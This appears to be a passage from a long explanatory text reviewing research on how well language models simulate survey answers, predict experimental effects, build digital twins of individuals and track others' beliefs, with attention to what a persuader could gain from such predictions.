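Researchers simulate a survey respondent by describing a person to a language model and asking how that person would answer. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using short descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys. With enough descriptions, in the same proportions as the population, the answers together form a simulated poll. Li and Ji used longer descriptions in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). One described a 39-year-old American man with a college education who rated himself 87 out of 100 on social conservatism, owned a freezer and a vacuum cleaner, and thought that 51% of climate scientists believed in human-caused climate change.

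In an early test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. The answers fit some groups much better than others, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group only partly helped. In another early test, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied too little from person to person. The relationships between traits and answers also differed from those in real surveys and changed with the wording of the prompt.

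Too little variation in simulated answers can be a serious problem even when the average is right. Suppose half a town rates its mayor 20 out of 100 and the other half rates her 80. A simulation in which everyone answers 50 gets the average right, but it could lead a campaign to write leaflets for residents with no strong feelings about the mayor, when the town has no such residents.

Better prompts can restore some of the variation. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that Nicole Meister and her colleagues got a more realistic spread of answers by asking a model for 30 people's answers at once, or by asking it to state how answers would be distributed. Showing the model how the group had answered a related question worked even better, though it helped more with opinions than with tastes. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad probably distrusts other technology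 too, but someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries.

A recent test suggests that these problems have persisted as models improved. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compares three of the American polling organization's surveys from early 2026 with versions simulated by Claude Opus 4.6. Under the procedure in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each simulated respondent stood in for one real panelist, and each survey had between 3,398 and 6,700 simulated respondents. The simulated percentages missed the real ones by an average of 12 points. With an error of that size, a simulated poll would show 62% or 38% approval when the real figure was 50%.

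The errors were large for every group, averaging 11.9 points for college graduates, 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans and people who lean Republican. People who rarely or never use the internet were also among the groups that the model simulated worst, perhaps because they write little of the text that models are trained on. The survey with the largest errors included factual questions about international affairs and the Constitution. The model may have overestimated how many people would answer these correctly because it could answer them correctly itself. Pew ran the model at a low reasoning setting, so it might have done better at a higher one.

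*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports a more favorable result. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Knowing what people in general prefer would be enough to produce this result, without any knowledge of the individual. If 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a system that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

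### Simulating an experiment

Ashwini Ashokkumar led the largest test of whether models can predict shifts in opinion, which she published with Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer in *Nature* in July 2026. It also covered the vaccine posts mentioned earlier. The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had registered each experiment's plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

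To predict an effect, the team gave GPT-4 the profile of an invented American, the material shown to real participants in one condition, and the survey question with its answer scale. The profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper *taz*. GPT-4 then estimated how the invented person would answer. The team repeated this for many profiles, averaged the answers in each condition and subtracted one average from the other.

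Suppose GPT-4 simulates people's answers to a question about how willing they are to get a vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the answers average 64 among simulated people who read a message and 58 among those who did not, the predicted effect of the message is 6 points. If GPT-4 overestimates everybody's willingness by 12 points, the real averages are 52 and 46, and the difference is still 6. An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out, so a model can miss the percentages in a poll by 12 points and still predict the result of an experiment.

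In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real results for 476 effects. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the predictions put about 82% of pairs of effects in the right order. The *Nature* version also reports strong correlations for GPT-4 and prominent open models, and finds GPT-4 about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

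Language models' ability to predict experimental results seems to have appeared quite suddenly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real effects, while GPT-4's reached 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. This is only one experiment, but the gap between the two models is large enough to take seriously.

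GPT-4's predictions were less accurate on the *Nature* study's second archive, which contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though their correlations with the results were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many interventions, usually on the same outcome. These results may be a better guide to what a persuader could do, because a campaign usually has to choose between messages about one issue. Across 70 unrelated experiments, part of a model's correlation can come from predicting that some opinions are easier to change than others. Opinions about an obscure regulation, for example, probably shift more than opinions about abortion, but predicting that difference doesn't help a campaign choose between two messages about the same regulation.

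Results are also uneven beyond surveys. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. Field experiments take place in people's ordinary lives, so they often measure what people do. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 did worse on experiments about gender and on those outside the West.

A persuader who wants to tailor messages needs to predict interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose a message about the cost of a railway line raises support by 4 points among commuters and lowers it by 2 among farmers. A campaign that knows only the average effect would send it to both groups. In another test cited in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main (average) effects but only 47% of the interactions. This suggests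 that GPT-4 predicts average effects better than it predicts how they vary, though the evidence is indirect because most psychology experiments don't compare how different groups respond to a message.

### Predictions that are twice too large

GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects. Human forecasters exaggerated in the same way, according to taz. The study could still find a strong correlation because exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't lower a correlation. To take an invented example, a campaign asks a language model to predict how many percentage points each of its five messages will add to support.

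| Message | Predicted effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| D | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| E | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The predicted and real effects have a correlation of 0.998, but the predictions average 4 points and the real effects average 2. The campaign would correctly choose message E and gain 3.5 points, instead of the 2 it could expect from a message picked at random. It could make this choice in an afternoon without asking any voters. But if it needed to gain 5 points to win, it would lose after wrongly expecting E to be enough.

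A small experiment on real people can correct much of this. If the campaign tests only message C and finds an effect of 2 points instead of the predicted 4.1, it can multiply every prediction by 2/4.1. The corrected predictions are then within 0.2 points of the real effects. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, recommends a more careful version, in which researchers run the same pilot study on people and a language model and use the comparison to correct the model's errors. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast such methods with the looser practice of adjusting prompts until simulated people seem interchangeable with real ones.

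The correction works in the example because the exaggeration is about the same for every message, but real exaggeration varies more. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which simulations overestimated effects by 2 to 10 times and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time. If a model doubled the effect of one message and multiplied the effect of another by ten, it could easily rank the weaker message first.

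### Training on human choices

Some researchers have trained language models further on records of what people chose in experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, using Psych-101, a data set of over 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists Centaur among the field's compelling results because it outperformed existing cognitive models, which psychologists build to explain particular kinds of decision.

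Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a single theory of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that the same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that Centaur may have learned patterns specific to its data set.

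The second objection matters more to a persuader. A campaign can use a correct prediction without a theory of cognition, but a model that has learned patterns specific to one set of experiments could fail on a new one, as the taxi network did on detours.

Kolluri and colleagues built a data set called SocSci210 from 210 American social science experiments, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people, and used it to train two small open models. The models learned to predict a person's answer from their demographic profile, the experimental condition and the question. Kolluri and colleagues then tested the models on studies that were not in the training data. They measured how far the distribution of predicted answers in each condition was from the real one, which shows whether a model gets the spread of opinion right as well as the average.

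On studies it had never seen, the better of the two models was 26% closer to the real answers than the same model before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o. The absolute improvement is small because, on a scale from 0 to 1, even guessing that all answers are equally common is off by only about 0.2, and the best achievable error is about 0.1. If GPT-4o were off by 0.2, a 13% improvement would be 0.026.

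The improvement was much larger, at 71%, when the model had trained on some of an experiment's conditions before predicting the rest. A persuader with records of earlier campaigns on the same issue would have similar data, and those records might help more than a more capable general model would.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

SocSci210's measure compares predicted and real answers within each condition, so it can miss whether a model correctly predicts how much a message persuades people. Suppose support for a policy averages 60 without a message and 65 with it. One model predicts 50 and 55, so both averages are off by 10 points but the effect is exactly right. A second model predicts 60 and 60. Its averages are much closer to the real ones, but it wrongly predicts that the message has no effect.

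Li and Ji tested whether models that give realistic answers also predict effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries answered questions about climate change, either right away or after one of 11 messages or exercises on the subject. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and behavior, using a task that let people plant up to eight real trees, and converted all three measures to a scale from 0 to 100. Li and Ji then had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate each participant.

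The language models were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on individual people's scores, slightly more than two ordinary statistical methods trained on the experiment's own data (23.0 and 23.7). But the language models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on the treatment effects, about twice as much as the statistical methods (4.3 and 4.4). An error of nine points is about as large as the effect of the political chatbots in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

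Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so the simulated effects were hardly more likely to be accurate in countries where the simulated people looked realistic. Noise in the real data may partly explain the weak correlation. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each condition had only about 80 people per country on average, too few to estimate the real effect in one country precisely.

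Noise is a less convincing explanation for what happened when Li and Ji tried to improve the models. They first gave each model the answers of six similar people from the same country and condition, which made the simulated individuals more realistic. For behavior, however, the error in Gemini's predicted effects rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points, and Claude's rose from 8.4 to 44.2. They also had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. This reduced the average error in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points but did not consistently make the individual answers more realistic. A developer who could check only the individual answers would often have chosen the method that predicted the effects less accurately.

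Behavior was the hardest outcome to predict, perhaps because the simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations and 0.75 when the model reasoned from values to actions. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. The models' predicted effects on belief generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on behavior rose in some cases and fell in others.

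This fits the earlier concern that text records what people say better than what they do afterward. It also limits such a model's use for persuasion. A charity could use one to choose the appeal people will agree with most, but that appeal might not raise more money. But Li and Ji's models were small and already old, and all three of their data sets concerned climate change, so newer systems could do better on other subjects.

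Which groups a model predicts best also differs between survey answers and experimental effects. Pew's simulated answers were least accurate for Republicans, but Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experimental effects somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The two tests used different models, so the contrast may not be reliable. Still, a campaign shouldn't assume that a model that predicts a group's opinions poorly will also predict the group's reactions poorly.

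### Forecasting economics experiments

The most recent evidence, which includes much newer models, comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked the models to predict the results. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. The models forecast the effect directly instead of simulating people, and gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

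Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ on an outcome. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.1 would be 2.5 points. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and its average error was 0.098. These errors are small partly because most effects in economics are small. Guessing the average effect from the other papers every time would have given an average error of 0.122, about a quarter higher than Astra's.

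Vivalt's main measure squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. On this measure, Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from guessing the average. The table shows the results for the same 21 papers.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
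| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the next models, and the differences among the later models are too small to support strong conclusions. If the trend holds, each new generation may improve less than the last.

The exaggeration was also much smaller. When Astra forecast that one effect would be 0.10 larger than another, the reported difference was typically about 0.086. GPT-4's simulated differences in the *Nature* study were about twice the real ones. But Vivalt's models had the full study plans and forecast effects directly, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models predict effect sizes better. GPT-4 might have exaggerated less under the same conditions.

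Most of the models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. The 80% ranges from every model but GPT-5.1 contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, while GPT-5.1's did so only 65.3% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a persuader could use the width of the range to decide whether to trust a model's prediction about a message or test the message on people first.

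Li and Ji's models were least accurate on behavior, such as purchases, which many economics experiments measure. But Vivalt's averages pool many outcomes. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and the sample left out results that nobody could match to a forecasting question. The forecasts could therefore be less accurate for a campaign with a vague idea and no plan. Vivalt found that models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions.

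### Whether the models had seen the results before

In all of these tests, the models may have memorized the results, because their training text includes published research. A model that seems to predict a famous experiment may just be recalling it.

GPT-4's predictions were no worse for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, which is evidence that memorization does not explain its success. In the earlier version of the study, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished experiments, against 0.85 overall. The correlations for such experiments also stayed high in the *Nature* version. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the pattern of answers months before anyone had given them, so it could not have recalled them.

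Newer models are harder to check. Hewitt told Miller that these models are trained on more recent studies and that some can search the web. He suggested that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

Vivalt instead used papers that appeared after each model's stated cutoff, which for GPT-6 Astra is 30 April 2026, and turned off web search. She also searched for earlier disclosures of the results, for example in talks or on the researchers' websites, and excluded any paper that had one. She then asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, so leakage was a real risk. Every model still did better than guessing the average effect after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had forecast best, so a few leaked results can't explain the findings.

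A weaker version of the objection applies even to experiments published after a model's training data was collected. A new experiment on vaccine messages may closely resemble dozens of old ones, so a model could predict its result from how such experiments usually turn out, without working out how anyone would react. Human experts do much the same, and this may be enough for a campaign that uses familiar appeals on familiar issues.

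It would be less useful for an appeal or an audience unlike any in the research. GPT-4's poorer results on field experiments outside the West are consistent with this, as are the results from Kolluri and colleagues. Their model's predictions improved by 71% when it had seen other conditions of the same experiment, and by 26% for entirely new studies.

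## Predicting the answers of one particular person

To predict which of two commuters opposes the railway, a persuader needs information about each commuter, not just predictions about groups. Researchers have measured how much such information helps by building digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each represent one real person. Researchers usually give twins far more information than a chatbot could infer from someone's posts, so the twins' accuracy probably overestimates how well a persuader could predict a stranger.

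### Building and scoring a twin

To build a twin, researchers ask a person many questions or interview them at length. They put the answers into a language model's prompt, add a new question and tell the model to answer as that person would. The model needs no further training. The person also answers the new question, and the researchers compare the two answers.

For questions with a numerical scale, a common score is:

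accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

The mean absolute deviation is the twins' average error, and the range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

People don't always repeat their own answers, however. Someone who picks 5 today may pick 6 in two weeks for no particular reason, and it would be unfair to expect a twin to predict that. Many researchers therefore also report:

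normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ accuracy with which the person repeats their own answers

If a twin matches 68% of a person's answers and the person answers 80% of the questions the same way two weeks later, the normalized accuracy is 0.85. A score of 1 means the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

### Twins from interviews and long questionnaires

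The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who first released their study in 2024. An AI interviewer talked for two hours with each of 1,052 people, a representative sample of Americans, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these twins reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised this to 0.86. The twins scored lower on a Big Five personality questionnaire (0.80) and on economic games (0.66), where people make choices about money.

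Twins that had only demographic information reached 0.74 on the General Social Survey, so most of the 0.83 was available without the interview. The interview still added 0.09, which suggests that a language model can learn something about a person from a long conversation.

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to create "digital twins" that simulated individual respondents. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins' accuracy was 0.72, or 0.88 when normalized. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) caution that Toubia's team did not compare the twins with versions given only demographic information, and that many of the questions came from famous psychology experiments, which the model had probably read about.

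### A larger test on new questions

Peng and colleagues, including several of the creators of Twin-2K-500, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies. The studies, registered in advance, measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to the likelihood of applying for a job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part. Each person's twin ran on GPT-4.1, with a prompt containing about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers on topics such as personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money.

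The team also had the model answer with less information, and added random answers as a baseline.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of 1.51 points. Without any information about the person, the error was 1.60 points, so 500 answers reduced it by less than a tenth of a point. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using the 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

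Random answers scored 0.629, and normalizing makes such scores look better because it divides them by how accurately people repeat their own answers. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, that accuracy was about 0.82. If it were the same for the new questions, normalized accuracy would be 0.91 for the twins and 0.77 for random answers.

The full record raised the correlation across people more, though it was still low at 0.197. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins put about 56% of pairs of people in the right order, compared with 55% for the versions with only demographic facts. The correlation of 0.080 without personal information doesn't show insight into anyone, since some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

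The twins could sometimes tell people apart fairly well. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, though accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlations were generally higher for questions about personality, conflict and technology than for political questions and questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others.

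The weak results might mean that the model used the records poorly, or that the records contained little useful information. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical algorithm on other participants' answers to the same questions, together with their full records. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, matched the algorithm's correlation when it was trained on about 180 people, but matched its accuracy only when it was trained on about 75.

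The records were therefore a large part of the problem, and it is hard to blame the low correlations only on the model having a shallow grasp of people. Someone's answers to 500 questions may reveal little about whether they would share a particular article. Researchers might extract more from the records with a better algorithm or more participants, so 0.29 isn't a hard limit.

### Five ways the twins differed from people

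Peng and colleagues grouped the twins' errors into five kinds.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins with the full record answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the real people |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views |
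| Ideological bias | Twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people were |
| Excessive rationality | Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, while people made mistakes |

The first two matter most for predicting individuals. On average, the twins' answers differed from the real people's by 0.252 of the answer scale. They differed by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those it gave with demographic facts alone. The 500 answers changed the model's answers, but not enough to match the real people's.

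These distances may overstate the stereotyping, however, because some of the gap would exist even if the twins used no stereotypes. Different versions of a twin run on the same model and share its tendencies, while people's answers include random variation that no twin could reproduce.

Some newer models still answer more rationally than people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the Twin-2K-500 twins on six other models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, they report refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% for five of the models. When a question mentioned another number first to sway estimates of how many countries Africa has, several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. Most of the models reproduced between 5 and 7 of the 16 psychological effects that the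 real participants showed. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this problem may be getting smaller.

Even successes of this kind can mislead. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins share people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic version.

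### Two meanings of correlation

Park's team reported a much higher correlation than Peng's, but the two teams measured different things. Park's team calculated the correlation across questions for each person, which is high if the twin gives high and low answers to the same questions as the person does. Peng's team calculated the correlation across people for each question.

The invented answers below show how much the two can differ. Four people and their twins rate their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The person's answer comes first in each pair.

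| | "Family comes first" | "I enjoy parties" | "My taxes are too low" | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 5 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 7, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0.98 |
| Cara | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 1, 1 | 0.87 |
| Dan | 5, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 0.92 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

All four twins mostly reflect the general tendency to value family and dislike taxes, so each looks like an excellent copy when compared with its own person. But within each column, you can't tell from the twins' answers who agrees more. For example, Ana and Ben feel more strongly about family than Cara and Dan do, but the twins' answers average 5.5 for both pairs.

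The twins' accuracy is also high, at 0.83, but a system that gave everyone the answers 6, 4 and 2 would have exactly the same accuracy using only these four people's average answers.

Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in real data. In the Twin-2K-500 tests, correlations across questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlation across people was no higher than random answers could produce. The two sets of results are compatible because a high correlation across questions mostly requires knowledge of people in general. A persuader choosing between two voters needs a high correlation across people.

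This doesn't explain everything, because Park's interviews also raised normalized accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83, a much larger gain than in Peng's study. One possible reason is that the interviews covered some of the same topics as the survey. Park's data are not public, and Peng and colleagues point out that the result is hard to evaluate without knowing how much the interviews and survey overlapped.

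### When the record resembles the question

Later work suggests that overlap makes a large difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German survey. They randomly set aside 183 of the survey's questions and had three small open models predict each person's answers to them from up to 766 of that person's other answers. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. That correlation is three times as high as in Peng's study, and a model that achieved it would rank about 70% of pairs of people in the right order.

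Personal information also helped far more than in Peng's study. In one setup, it raised Qwen 3's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for Peng's twins. With Qwen 3's best setup, the correlation rose from 0.299 with basic demographic facts to 0.590 with the full record.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German questions reveal more about individuals. But they drew the test questions from the same survey as the record, and about two thirds of those questions concerned migration, housing, work or income. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. If someone's record shows that they rent a small apartment in a city, a model can easily guess whether they own a garden. The high correlation is little evidence of how well a model can predict their reaction to an argument, which is a different task.

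Zhang and Ma provide more direct evidence that relevance matters more than volume. When they had twins fill in a Big Five questionnaire, answers closely related to personality were nearly as useful as the whole record, while demographic facts alone were much less useful. A few remarks about the issue at hand could therefore help a persuader more than a long file on unrelated subjects.

The gains were smaller when the questions came from separate surveys and a later year. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that has questioned the same households for years. They gave models each person's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023, then had them predict that person's answers to the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires. GPT-5.4 predicted the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time with no personal information,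 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's record and the most relevant earlier answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score of any model, 53.6%.

The twins were better at reproducing the spread of answers across the whole group. GPT-5.4's distance from the real distribution fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the fullest record, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. Part of that improvement is almost automatic, since a model with no information about anyone has little basis for varying its answers. But when Jia and colleagues sorted people into clusters by their answers, the twins' clusters barely resembled the real ones.

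Jia's twins were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and least accurate for people with rare ones. The commuter whose brother would lose part of his farm is more likely to be in the second group. Her record could still help, because individual information is most useful when the usual guess is wrong. In the German study, going from basic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions that the model found hardest without personal information, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest.

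### Better-organized records and newer models

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tried to get more accurate predictions from the same survey answers. They had a language model sort each person's answers into three profiles, covering their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. In a test on 100 people from Twin-2K-500 with two small versions of GPT-5.4, using the profiles instead of the raw answers raised accuracy by 1.27 points on one version and 1.19 on the other.

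Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value, such as their budget and their attitude to risk. Letting the model draw bolder inferences about a person did not reliably help. The gain also depended heavily on 40 questions about prices, which made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, only one of the two models still improved reliably.

Organizing a record can also remove information. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that predictions from prose summaries were less accurate than predictions from the original questions and answers, by up to 9.8 points with the full record. One woman had chosen the lowest of six options for whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her. Her summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed, so the model had no information about how firmly she had answered.

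Newer models have not reliably improved the twins either. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, as well as with Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. The best correlation, 0.232, still came from GPT-4.1, set to answer less randomly. In Zhang and Ma's tests, accuracy on the original Twin-2K-500 questions ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model did about as well as GPT-4.1-mini had. One clear improvement is that the answers of Qwen 3's twins in the German study varied almost exactly as much as the real people's did, though that alone doesn't mean the unusual answers came from the twins of the people who gave them.

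*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test, which is whether twins can replace some of the people in an experiment. Besides reproducing the average effect, the twins must predict who will answer above or below the average among people who saw the same message. If the correlation between these predictions and the real answers is ρ, the twins can remove at most ρ² of the statistical noise that comes from having a limited number of participants. To make up for a 10% shortage of participants, ρ² must be at least 0.10, which means a ρ of at least about 0.32.

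The twins fell far short, with a median correlation of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.260 across 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, fairly close to the real 0.76. But the correlation was 0.003, so they gave essentially no information about which people would answer above or below the average for the wording they saw. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

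These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the experiments had little to do with the information in people's records. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an easier test with newer models, using a study in which a person's party is obviously relevant. In that study, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4.1-mini at predicting how far each party misjudges the other, with an average error of 23.3 points compared with 44.8. It was only slightly better at telling members of the same party apart, with a correlation with individual answers within each party of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini.

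## Tests of tracking what another person believes

A digital twin works from a fixed record, but a target's beliefs can change with every message. Suppose a caller posing as an employee asks a technician to reset a password, and the technician mentions that he has just seen that employee in the hallway. The caller has to work out what the technician now believes and recognize that the old story will no longer work. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this skill, from recognizing a false belief in a story to finding out what a target wants and using that to change the target's choice.

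### The false-belief test

Psychologists devised the false-belief test for young children, who typically learn to track other people's beliefs between the ages of four and six. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she reads the label. The child must say what Sam believes is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, but a child who can't separate Sam's belief from the facts will say popcorn.

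Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave this story to GPT-3.5 in early 2023, followed by unfinished sentences. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reports the probabilities the model gave to the next words. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After a sentence where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. In another version of the test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

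Kosinski concluded that GPT-3.5 performed about as well as nine-year-olds. He later tested 11 models on 40 custom tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that six-year-olds perform similarly. The comparison age fell even though GPT-4 was the newer model, so these ages depend as much on the tests as on the models.

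### Small changes, wrong answers

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers. He made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it contained chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark had moved the cat to the box, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket. All eight of Ullman's changes produced errors like these. Even an accidental double space in one prompt changed an answer from popcorn to chocolate.

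Some of these errors may have little to do with minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container can tell what is in it. This failure is partly a gap in knowledge about objects, but it still leads to a wrong prediction about Sam.

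In July 2024, James Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison of models and people in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and outperformed them on tests of irony and other nonliteral language. But many of the tests came from earlier publications that were probably in GPT-4's training data. The overview also describes research in which GPT-4 passed a standard test of what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

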